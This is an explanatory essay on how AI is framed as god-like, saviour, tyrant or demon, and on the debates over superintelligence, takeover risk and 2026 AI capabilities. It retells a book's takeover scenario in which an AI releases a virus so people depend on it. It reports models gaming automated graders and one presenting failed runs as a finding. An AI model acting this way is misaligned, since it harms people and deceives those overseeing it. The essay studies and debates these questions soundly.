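# Public Fear and Hope about AI as a God-Like Power

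## What people mean when they call AI god-like

Engineers, investors, journalists and clergy have described advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a god, a saviour, a tyrant and a demon. Some of them intend a comparison and a few mean it literally. God-like framing means describing AI with attributes that people usually give to a deity, such as unlimited knowledge or power. It occurs in promises and in warnings. Christianity Today's *The Silicon Calf* (2025) finds an "almost-theological texture" in both the fear that machines will subjugate humanity and the hope of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects AI to end disease and poverty and perhaps death.

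People who call AI god-like usually mean a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. *ASI as the New God* (Uyar, 2024) counts wisdom and social ability among those tasks. Uyar defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), a less capable system, as a machine whose ability to understand and learn matches a human's. Public debate often treats the two as the same, so readers have to check which one a writer means by "god-like".

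In this debate, existential risk means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. AI safety research is technical and policy work to keep AI systems under control and prevent serious harm from them.

### From the "ultraintelligent machine" to "God-like AI"

The idea is older than the religious vocabulary. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument that Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, built on this definition is short. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. (The argument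 assumes that each round of design yields enough improvement to keep the process going, which the definition alone does not guarantee.)

In 1965, Good drew from this a hope that the machine would save humanity and a worry about how to control it, and neither depended on a deity. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* reproduces his line that the survival of man depends on building the machine early. A longer extract on Bookmate includes his claim that the machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

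A 2004 Stanford student project reported the AI researcher Hugo de Garis's fear that "artilects", his word for "godlike massively intelligent" machines, might wipe humans out. In *The Artilect War*, de Garis quantifies "godlike" by comparing such a machine with the human brain. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by ten thousand connections each and ten bits per second per connection, and gets 10<sup>16</sup> bits per second for the brain. A hand-held machine that stored one bit on each atom could reach 10<sup>40</sup>, which is 10<sup>24</sup> times as much. This ratio compares only switching speeds, and de Garis himself says the machine would be godlike in intelligence only if neuroscience showed how to make it intelligent. He expected storage at one bit per atom by about 2020, but that date has passed without any such device.

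On 24 October 2014, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, compared developing AI to summoning a demon while taking questions at a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) gives the date and reports his guess that AI is humanity's "biggest existential threat". Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'* quotes the longer remark: "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon." Musk then recalled the stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon he has summoned, and turns out to be wrong. At the same conference, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?*, he said that governments need to begin regulating AI development.

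A year later Anthony Levandowski, an engineer of self-driving cars, took the comparison literally. He set up Way of the Future, a nonprofit religious corporation in California. Its stated aim in the 2015 filing, quoted in an article from the University of Chicago Divinity School, was to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence" and to improve society through worship of it. Hardly anyone knew of the church until *Wired* magazine reported on it in September 2017. Valentino (2024), in *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence*, credits Levandowski as the first to promote AI as God and file the paperwork. Filing the paperwork was new, but de Garis had already written of a "scientist's religion" whose followers would feel that they were building gods.

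Levandowski told *Wired*, in an interview quoted in Epstein's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, that by "god" he meant something "a billion times smarter than the smartest human", not a being that makes lightning or causes hurricanes. He asked what else anyone would call it. Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021) dates the dissolution of his church, Way of the Future, to the end of 2020, relying on records found by the news site TechCrunch. Epstein dates the closure to February 2021 and adds that the church's last $172,000 or so went to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation. In November 2023 Levandowski announced a relaunch and spoke of a "couple thousand people" joining him. That is his own figure, and it would be a tiny congregation even if exact. Although the church was registered with the tax authorities, it is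 poor evidence of what the public believes.

The phrase "God-like AI" reached a wide readership in April 2023 through a *Financial Times* essay by Ian Hogarth, an investor in more than 50 AI companies. Hogarth argued that companies should slow their race to build it because it "could be a force beyond our control or understanding", as quoted in Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023). De Garis had already been calling such machines godlike for most of two decades.

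Two months after the essay, the British government made Hogarth chair of a taskforce with an initial £100 million and a brief to lead AI safety research, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth told TIME, for its profile *Ian Hogarth* (2023), that the taskforce would put near-term risks first, including cyberattacks that use AI coding tools and the design of dangerous pathogens. Calling AI god-like did not keep him out of government, though it is unknown whether it helped him get the job. It also did not commit his researchers to concentrating on runaway superintelligence.

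### The attributes, one at a time

Calling AI "god-like" combines several claims, and a person can accept some of them and reject the rest. Uyar gives the fullest comparison between AI and God, basing his idea of an all-powerful God mainly on Western theism and Islam.

A deity's power is unlimited. Uyar grants that no machine could have unlimited power, but expects people to react to the unusual breadth of a machine's abilities instead. His example is a one-dollar calculator. Nobody checks its multiplication, so people already treat it as all-powerful for the few operations it performs. The example is weaker than it looks, because a calculator's reliability gives it no power over anyone. Only the habit of not checking carries over to a superintelligence. Uyar also notes that a god creates the universe, while a machine could at most create virtual worlds.

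**Knowledge.** An all-knowing god knows every thought and every future event. A superintelligence would make forecasts from data, which Uyar imagines flowing in from the internet, household appliances and industrial sensors. Forecasts are probabilities, and some fail. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, gave a House of Lords inquiry a reason people forget this (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He said that because digital computers run on logic, people assume a program that learns from data must also be correct, but it will make mistakes that come from the data.

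**Presence everywhere.** AI falls short of a god's presence partly because it depends on infrastructure. Uyar cites 5.35 billion internet users in January 2024, about 66% of the world's population, all of whom a networked AI could reach. They would still need a device, whereas a believer needs only to pray, although Uyar thinks brain implants might remove that difference. Hopeful writers who describe AI as present everywhere tend to mean that people can reach it from anywhere, while fearful writers tend to mean that it watches people everywhere.

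**Inscrutability.** Engineers call a model a black box when they cannot trace how it reaches its outputs. *Prompts and Prayers* (Cheres, Groza and colleagues, 2026) compares the black box to the mysteries of faith, since in both cases people accept an answer without an explanation. Axios makes the same comparison with a joke about moving in mysterious ways, then notes that a subdiscipline exists to explain what AI systems do. Believers may hold that God is beyond understanding in principle, while computer scientists treat opacity as a defect to work on. Uyar, however, expects it to get worse as systems become more complex.

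**Goodness** is the divine attribute that applies least well to AI. Uyar writes that a superintelligence might develop a moral outlook that diverges from human expectations, and that it would have no inherent moral authority. He sees a danger that people would grant it that authority anyway. For example, a system that had ended a world war and prevented a dozen others could name 100 people who must die tomorrow for the good of future generations, at a point when nobody questioned its ethics any more. Levandowski was surprisingly guarded when he relaunched his church. He spoke of things that can "see everything, be everywhere, know everything", and *maybe* help us.

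The four popular images differ mostly in whether they portray the AI as good. People who use these images rarely list the AI's attributes, so the table is an inference from their wording, not a finding about what any group believes.

| | God | Saviour | Tyrant | Demon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Close to complete | Enough to solve what defeats people | Knowledge of its subjects | More than its summoner expects |
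| Power | Beyond any human | Over disease, poverty, work or death | Over people | Beyond its makers' control |
| Presence everywhere | Yes | Matters little | Yes, as surveillance | Matters little |
| Inscrutability | Yes, and people accept it | Mostly drops out | Varies | Yes, and it is a threat |
| Goodness | Assumed or left open | Essential | Missing | Reversed |

The demon is therefore a more specific image than the god. Musk's story is about control, because it concerns a person who believes in his own safeguards, and it would still work if the demon knew rather little. The saviour image, in which AI delivers people from disease, poverty, work or death, is specific in a different way because it depends entirely on the AI being good.

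Some writers apply the word "god-like" to people instead of machines. Christianity Today describes Kurzweil's future as one in which humans merge with AI and become like gods themselves. De Garis calls people who would want this "Cyborgs" and predicts that opponents of artilects would see little difference between them and artilects. An interviewee in Farsight, a magazine on the future, says that "God-like" fits AI easily only for someone with a very simplistic view of gods. The complaint is fair, because a list of superpowers leaves out most of what worshippers care about.

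### A machine that rules, or people who rule by means of one

The tyrant image is the picture of AI as a ruler over people, and it has two meanings that call for different remedies.

In one sense of "god-like," the machine rules over humans. De Garis calls the issue "species dominance" and asks what would become of humans as the "Number 2 species." Those who oppose building artilects (artificial intellects) fear that the machines would come to see people as pests. A machine could also come to rule without defeating anyone. In Uyar's "technocratic theocracy," a society hands its decisions to a superintelligence because people think it infallible.

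In the other kind of tyranny, people use the machine to rule. Lawrence told the Lords inquiry that software engineers are the modern equivalent of scribes, a guild with "an incredible amount of power over Governments", and he wanted to know who builds and controls the models. This kind of tyranny requires only that a group control systems everyone else depends on, even if those systems are not superintelligent and have no aims of their own.

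Much popular language doesn't specify who would hold the power. Cheres and colleagues quote a Reddit user who warned of a "Cyborg Theocracy", in which algorithmic optimisation becomes a sacred mandate. The ruler there could be the algorithm or the officials who invoke it. The god image may even help such officials, because a person who speaks for an infallible machine is hard to contradict.

The difference matters for policy because research on keeping AI under control addresses the fear that AI itself will rule. By itself, that research does nothing to stop people from ruling through an AI they own, and a perfectly obedient AI would help them. Someone who fears this second outcome has more reason to ask for limits on companies and governments. A pollster who asks whether AI will "take control" without specifying whether people would be directing it will count both groups together.

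### What people disagree about

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some of its aspects stand out and others recede. A framing effect is a change in opinion that the presentation causes, and researchers measure it by giving different versions to randomly chosen groups. De Garis's lectures show why the random groups are necessary. He used to ask his audiences to vote on whether humanity should build "godlike massively intelligent machines" despite the risk that they might wipe humanity out, and the result was usually somewhere between 40/60 and 60/40. Nobody can tell from this what the word "godlike" did, or the mention of extermination, because no comparable audience voted on a plainer question. (People who attend a lecture on artilects are not a cross-section of the public either.)

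Salience, by contrast, is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think are important. A person may tell a pollster that AI could destroy humanity but not mention AI when asked what worries them most.

Whether the public holds these images at all is disputed. They are easy to find online, but that is weak evidence of how common they are. Cheres and colleagues gathered 2,051 Reddit texts by searching for phrases such as "AI god" and "worship AI", so religious language was certain to turn up. Psychologists have looked for less obvious signs. In *God-like robots*, Spatola and Urbanska (2020) start from the idea that people both fear robots and AI and are drawn to them, much as they are with gods. They ran two experiments on how far people's mental pictures of robots and AI overlap with their pictures of gods. Even a clear overlap would not show whether people think of gods unprompted.

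It is also unclear whether the images change attitudes, and in which direction. Musk used the demon to argue for regulation. Uyar expects the god image to produce unquestioning acceptance, which would weaken the demand for oversight. A listener might also dismiss the whole subject, including AI safety research, as science fiction. All of these effects are plausible, and only comparisons between people who have and haven't encountered the image can show which ones occur.

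The hardest dispute is over whether calling AI god-like brings the public closer to expert opinion or takes it further away. Experts disagree with one another, and their views change. Uyar reports that experts in 2022 put an even chance of human-level AI in the 2060s, while forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus said the 2040s, then moved to about 2030 after the release of the language model GPT-4. These are estimates of timing, not danger. The god-like image can also move a person towards the experts who think the risk is serious while moving them away from everyone who knows that these systems make mistakes.

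## The case that superintelligence would have god-like power and the public should be told

Some people who call AI god-like mean it as a forecast. They expect a superintelligence to have more power over people than any government or weapon has had, and they think the public should be told this in language that conveys how much power that is. Those who expect catastrophe and those who expect salvation agree on most of this argument, and disagree mainly about whether anyone could control such a machine or rely on its goodwill.

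### The warning

In his 2023 essay, Hogarth warned that God-like AI could "usher in the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". According to Longreads' summary, he asked AI companies to invest more in alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), collaborate instead of competing, and be open to some government oversight.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) are much blunter in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares is its president. According to a *Book Review* on the forum LessWrong, they mean the title literally, but only for a superintelligence built with roughly current techniques under roughly present conditions. The reviewer agrees, after adding "probably" before "dies". The forecast could change if AI safety research produced better techniques.

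The book's central claim, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default. In a review of the book, Adler explains the reasoning through its comparison with space missions. A spacecraft can crash because its engineers failed to anticipate one condition at the destination, as seems to have happened to the Mars Polar Lander. Rocket engineers at least have a precise science, whereas AI companies are "still practicing alchemy" when they try to give a system particular goals. A space agency can also pay for another attempt after a crash, which would be impossible after losing control of a superintelligence.

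*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, in The Argument, retells the book's story of how such a loss might unfold. An AI releases a highly contagious virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, knowing that people will turn to it for cures. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as one possible scenario. In it, the AI gains power because people need it to save them, so their hope in AI contributes to the disaster.

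In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, gathered a wider coalition behind its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The Statement calls on governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that companies will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports the project. An early count on the Statement's website showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

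The Statement's wording is secular. It describes AI that outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and it lists dangers from economic obsolescence to extinction. Some signatories used grander language. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the actor Stephen Fry as saying that superintelligence would by definition be "a power that we could neither understand nor control". That does not follow from the definition. A machine could outperform people at every task and still obey them, and whether it would obey is the point in dispute.

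The signatories also had different worries. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained of companies that "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertising, and said this was what they meant by superintelligence. Someone could sign for Gordon-Levitt's reason without believing in a god-like machine, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of how many people believe in one.

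### The promise

Hogarth also sympathized with the hope he was warning against. His younger sister Rosemary, a doctor, learned in 2012 that she had an aggressive brain cancer with no known cure, and she died in 2015 while the family waited for a new treatment. "I understand why people want to believe," he wrote in a passage that the forum post *FT* reproduces. The people he called evangelists of God-like AI promise a mind that can solve problems humans have been unable to solve.

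Ray Kurzweil's version of that promise rests on a trend he calls the law of accelerating returns. Each generation of technology provides better tools for making the next, so progress speeds up, most visibly in the price and power of computers. Kurzweil extends the trend to predict human-level AI by 2029 and, by 2045, a merger of human and machine intelligence that he calls the Singularity. The law describes computing far better than medicine. Computers have become vastly cheaper over the decades, but new drugs have not, because they still have to be tested in people.

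Leaders of AI laboratories make similar promises on shorter timescales. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that powerful AI might bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years of its arrival. In April 2025 Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, said that AI might help end all disease, perhaps within a decade. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a smaller claim when the company released new models in November 2026, saying that they "can do amazing things" and that OpenAI still has work to do on making them nice to work with (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

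### The shared argument and the point of division

Both versions rest on three premises:

1. Great differences in intelligence bring great differences in power.
2. Companies are building systems that will exceed human ability in most fields.
3. People cannot choose well about something that others describe to them mildly.

If the first two claims are true, people will soon share the world with something that has as much advantage over them as they have over other animals. The third claim is that experts and campaigners should say so plainly. Good linked machine intelligence to human survival in 1965, but he was writing for specialists, while Hogarth, Yudkowsky and Soares write for the general public.

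None of the three premises establishes whether the power would be good for people. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows how to give a machine good aims, and a mind with other aims would have no reason to spare humanity. Kurzweil expects people to connect their brains to the machines, which would make superintelligence part of humanity rather than a rival. His answer requires the connection to work before an independent superintelligence appears. It also leaves open who would control the machines people merged with.

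Current models offer a little evidence on whether developers can direct their systems toward intended goals. According to Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews each major model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is good at producing what an automated grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. He calls the model "pretty misaligned". This supports the comparison with alchemy, though the stakes are low and users of today's models can try again. It is not evidence either way on whether a much more capable system would turn on people.

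Supporters of the Statement also challenge the hopeful version by denying that the benefits require a superintelligence. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore told the institute that companies should rapidly develop AI tools to cure diseases, but not autonomous machines that nobody can control. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called superintelligence "completely unnecessary". Believers in the promise can answer that some diseases may be too hard for narrow tools, just as the disease Hogarth's sister had was too hard for the doctors of her time. Nobody knows which diseases are too hard for narrow tools, so the disagreement is partly about medicine, and better tools could settle some of it without anyone building a superintelligence.

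Both sides may also be thinking of human rulers. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, called for systems incapable of harming people "whether through misalignment or malicious use". Misalignment means the machine acts on its own aims, while malicious use means people use it to rule or attack others. The Statement's warning about lost freedoms and civil liberties fits either case.

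### Does intelligence bring power?

The first premise is often illustrated with chess. The description of Yudkowsky and Soares's book predicts that superintelligences would "trivially crush us", as chess programs crush the best human players. But a chess program sees the whole board, and every move it chooses takes effect. In politics or war, information is missing and plans depend on other people carrying them out, and the most intelligent people in a country seldom run it.

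*Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* cites feats by exceptional people to defend the premise that superintelligence would have god-like power. In one example, a person using only a phone turns someone from hostile to cooperative within minutes. A comment below the essay adds that an AI might have every such skill at once, run many copies of itself and work faster. The examples show that influencing people requires no new physics, but they leave out the gifted talkers who failed.

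A deeper objection concerns the comparison with animals. *Limits to Learning* points out that crows, parrots, elephants, dolphins and octopuses have reached similar limits of intelligence despite being only distantly related, while humans seem to have gone far beyond their close genetic relatives. The essay draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who credits human success largely to knowledge that groups accumulate and pass on. If Henrich is right, a brilliant mind working alone might achieve rather little. But developers train an AI on much of what humanity has written down, and its copies can share what they learn. The premise holds up best as a claim about intelligence combined with stored knowledge and many willing workers.

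### What AI could and could not do in 2026

The second premise looks much stronger than it did when Hogarth wrote. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of problems meant to challenge research mathematicians, and has helped to solve long-open problems. In November 2026 an OpenAI system proved a result in Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces inside the atomic nucleus. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that the written proof is 1,147 pages long and that physicists appointed by OpenAI have affirmed the computer-checked version.

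Yet the same models often fail at office work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks from their own jobs at the research group Epoch AI, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. The best two models, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the criteria on average. The researchers count this as a failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of that work.

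In one failure, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. A competent junior researcher would be expected to check the set-up first. But the group had to drop one task, basic chart-making, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

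Within weeks, a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the successors of the earlier leaders. Again, none met the employee standard. Even a top place on Epoch's index of benchmark scores did not guarantee acceptable work.

Other testers also find a gap. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) present a benchmark covering eleven valuable fields, from chip design to law, on which the best model scores only 12%. They built it to be hard for the strongest systems, so the score is weak evidence of everyday competence. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges that Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. That standard leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most of what a job involves. Mollick calls the model's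 ability jagged because it is far above human level at some tasks and well below it at others that seem no harder.

Part of the explanation may be that a computer can check a proof, so developers can let a model attempt a problem many times and reward only the attempts that pass. No program can reliably determine whether a research plan is sensible or a chart is clear, and Hong and colleagues found models weakest on such open-ended tasks. The mathematical record shows that machines can surpass the best humans in a field where answers are easy to check. It is weaker evidence about "most fields", and weaker still about "essentially all cognitive tasks", the phrase that the Statement's drafters use.

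This uneven profile counts against the god image, which implies near-complete knowledge, but it weakens the warning less. A system might become dangerous by being superhuman only at, say, breaking into computers and improving AI software, and Musk's image of a demon doesn't imply broad knowledge. Mowshowitz thinks that a model with very high intelligence and very low wisdom is a "nightmare combination" as companies begin to automate AI research. Poor judgement about what people want is a reason to doubt that AI will soon run the world well, but not that it could do damage.

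### Intelligence is not omnipotence

Even a perfect thinker would be slowed by work that has to happen in the physical world. According to an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, a million AIs thinking a hundred times faster than people could design a rocket very quickly, but someone would still have to build and test it, and AI has limited room to speed up those steps. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* adds that much useful knowledge is tacit, held in people's minds and physical skills rather than in any text a model could read. It also argues that researchers at the frontier overestimate how fast anyone can change the world.

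Researchers recently made and tested 322 proteins that GPT-6.2 had helped to design, and 35 of them, about one in nine, attached to their targets, according to Linford's *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*. That may be an excellent rate for protein design, but nobody could have identified those 35 without making and testing all 322.

The boldest reply from people who expect god-like power is that humans are in no position to say what is impossible. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) illustrates this with a chimpanzee that feels safe from humans in a tree because it cannot imagine arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. This is a fair argument against overconfidence, but it gives no reason to expect any particular power, since it would support every claim about a superintelligence equally well. The story also leaves out the thousands of years of shared effort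 humans needed to get from the arrow to the helicopter. For nearly all of that time, a chimpanzee would have been right to ignore helicopters.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a narrower claim, that a superintelligence would push its technology close to the limits of physics, whatever form the technology took. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, on their book's website, they say this is easier to predict than the specific technologies in their final scenario, such as artificial versions of the cell's protein factories, which they concede are speculative. This answers the objection that the scenario relies on magic, but not the question of how quickly it could happen, which they list as an objection in *Resources for Chapter 6* and address in the book.

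AI may also come to run the experiments. Linford's *AI agent closes the lab loop with a gene therapy* describes a Claude agent that chose one gene therapy from 19 candidates, calculated where to inject it and operated on the brain of an epileptic mouse. The agent stopped when the equipment developed an error. With this kind of automation, a person no longer has to carry out the experiment, but the mouse still takes just as long to respond. A reader of Understanding AI replies that a takeover might not depend on physical testing if millions of copies of an AI were already working towards a shared goal.

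Amodei accepts most of the objection. His 2024 essay lists obstacles that intelligence cannot simply overcome, including slow experiments, missing data, human institutions and the laws of physics. These obstacles are why he predicts a century of medical progress in a decade rather than in even less time. A tenfold acceleration would still be the largest change in the history of medicine, but it is far from unlimited power. On the evidence so far, "god-like" is easier to defend as a description of how an advanced AI might compare with people than as a claim that it could do anything.

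### Would a milder description mislead people?

The third premise is that the public is tired of cautious, pre-tested messages and might turn against AI if someone made the case "in a clear and unambivalent way". Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* attributes this belief to MIRI's staff. The strategy also has a democratic argument behind it. The Statement makes public support a condition for building superintelligence, and people have not given that support if they think they are approving a better search engine.

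But people can speak plainly about the stakes without religious language. In 2023 AI researchers and company heads signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single secular sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei goes further and argues that it is dangerous to discuss practical technological goals in religious terms, even though his own promises are among the largest in the industry.

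Stating the case without ambivalence also makes it less accurate. The LessWrong reviewer who wanted a "probably" in the book's title is on the authors' side, and people who see only the title will not learn that such allies have doubts. The third premise therefore supports telling people how large the possible consequences are, but it gives much weaker support to leaving out the uncertainty or using the word "god".

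### What the view predicts about public opinion

If the warning version is right about audiences, a strong, plain description of superintelligence should make people more worried and more willing to restrict AI than a mild one does. It should also make them take AI safety research more seriously. Under the hopeful version, a strong description of cures and abundance should make people more enthusiastic about building the technology. Both versions are wrong about audiences if the strength of the description makes no difference, or if strong descriptions lead people to dismiss the subject.

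The third premise is about choosing well, so strong descriptions should leave people better informed as well as change their mood. People should be able to say, for instance, what a superintelligence is and how it differs from the chatbot on their phone. A message that frightened people but taught them nothing would count against the premise, even if it produced the policy campaigners want.

If the public is ready to turn against AI, as MIRI is betting, surveys should show opposition even before a campaign reaches people. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) does show it, although the pollsters first described the technology to respondents. After a successful campaign, more people should name AI unprompted as one of the country's main problems. And if hope and fear share their first two premises, enthusiasts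 and opponents should give similar answers about how powerful AI will become but differ over whether anyone will be able to control it.

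## The case that talk of god-like AI is exaggeration or a substitute religion

Critics make three separate complaints about describing AI as god-like. Some say the language exaggerates what AI can do and helps companies sell it. Others say AI futurism repeats the plot of apocalyptic religion. Still others say such language harms AI safety research, because opponents can dismiss the field as a cult. A person can hold one of these views without the others. Dario Amodei, for example, makes the third complaint but also predicts a century of medical progress in a decade.

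### Exaggeration that sells

The linguist Emily Bender objects first to the term "artificial intelligence". Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to a proposal by the computer scientist John McCarthy and three colleagues for a summer project at Dartmouth in 1956. McCarthy needed one label that would cover a diverse set of problems and appeal to a funder. Companies now apply it to programs that predict protein shapes, play Go, translate text and match photographs of faces. Bender says these are separate systems built for separate purposes, but the shared label leads people to imagine one thing that can learn anything. In Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), she says more rudely that companies who say "AI" mean "venture capitalists, please give us money".

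Bender's description still fits a chess engine and a protein predictor, but it fits a language model such as GPT-6 Astra poorly, because that single system handles both mathematics and office software. Her argument about the habit of overpromising is stronger. She recalls that funders cut back after critical reports in the United States in 1966 and Britain in 1973 that contrasted great enthusiasm with poor results.

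Bender thinks that frightening claims are advertising too, because a company that calls its product a danger to humanity is also calling it immensely powerful. In May 2026 she told the BBC that such warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" and distracted from environmental destruction and labour exploitation, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Computer-checked proofs have since substantiated the claims about mathematics, but nothing comparable supports the claims about ruling or exterminating people.

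In *The AI Con*, as KQED summarises it, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that AI's boosters and doomers are flip sides of the same coin. When Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on the existential threat of AI, Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, treated it as part of his "descent into doomerism". Sanders has no AI to sell, so commercial motives can explain his position only if somebody else's marketing misled him.

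In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offered a historical explanation for the likeness between people who hope AGI will bring utopia and people who fear it will cause extinction. They argued that both views come from a family of ideologies that descends from twentieth-century eugenics and includes transhumanism and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much AI safety research. If they are right, people have a reason to examine what the builders of AGI want, but this ancestry is not evidence about what AGI will be able to do.

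Other critics name different beneficiaries. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies to the cigarette executives who met at New York's Plaza Hotel in December 1953 and decided to answer unwelcome findings by asking for more research. It argues that AI companies protect themselves by flooding the debate with possible future risks. An essay for the LPE Project argues that employers use the threat of replacement to demand harder work for lower pay. Some companies that claimed to have replaced workers with AI later quietly rehired them, so the threat can be useful to an employer even if the AI does not work.

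Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, blames people outside the companies. He argues that doomers, by announcing that language models would soon change the world, gave the companies free publicity and encouraged the White House to think the models critical to the nation's survival. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, quotes the speech as an example of mythological language that misdirects public concern and policy. Trump used the term for a prize, although many campaigners use it for a hazard. The speech alone cannot show where he got the idea.

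The critics disagree about what the fear is supposed to achieve. Kayser-Bril thinks it is meant to prevent regulation, while David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, thought it was meant to bring regulation about. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gets rules written to suit itself. Different companies might pursue different strategies, but the same warnings can hardly be a dependable way both to prevent regulation and to bring it about.

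Some people have also made sacrifices to warn about AI. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about risk, and he puts the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%, according to Fortune (2026). His departure is evidence that he is sincere, but not that his estimate is right.

The tobacco comparison would be much stronger with evidence like the internal records that eventually exposed the tobacco companies, such as a memo in which an AI company plans a warning for its effect on investors or legislators. An experiment could test the effect of warnings without establishing the motive. Researchers would randomly assign people to read a product announcement with or without a warning about extinction, then ask how capable the product seems and whether they would pay for it. If the warning made the product seem more capable and made people more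 willing to pay, companies would profit from such language whatever they intended. Testing whether warnings also distract people from present harms would require a different experiment that measures concern about both present harms and extinction.

### "Normal" technology, and how normal it still looks

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the god-like framing of AI for a different reason. They expect AI to transform society, as electricity did, but think people will remain in charge of it. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use the title phrase to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend treating it as a tool that people can and should control.

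Their argument about speed separates four stages:

1. **Invention:** researchers develop new AI methods.
2. **Innovation:** companies turn the methods into products.
3. **Adoption:** people and organisations decide to use the products.
4. **Diffusion:** use spreads through the economy, and institutions change to accommodate it.

Each stage takes time, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the full effects to take decades even if invention is fast. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. More intelligent machines would not by themselves remove that kind of delay.

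The argument also concerns control. Narayanan and Kapoor propose breaking "intelligence" into capability (roughly, what a system can do) and power (how far it can change the world around it) (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). People who assume that capability brings power make superintelligence sound like a deity. If the two are separate, people can limit a very capable system's power by restricting its access, money and authority. Narayanan and Kapoor consider "superintelligent" AI, as usually conceived, an incoherent idea, and they think control does not require a scientific breakthrough.

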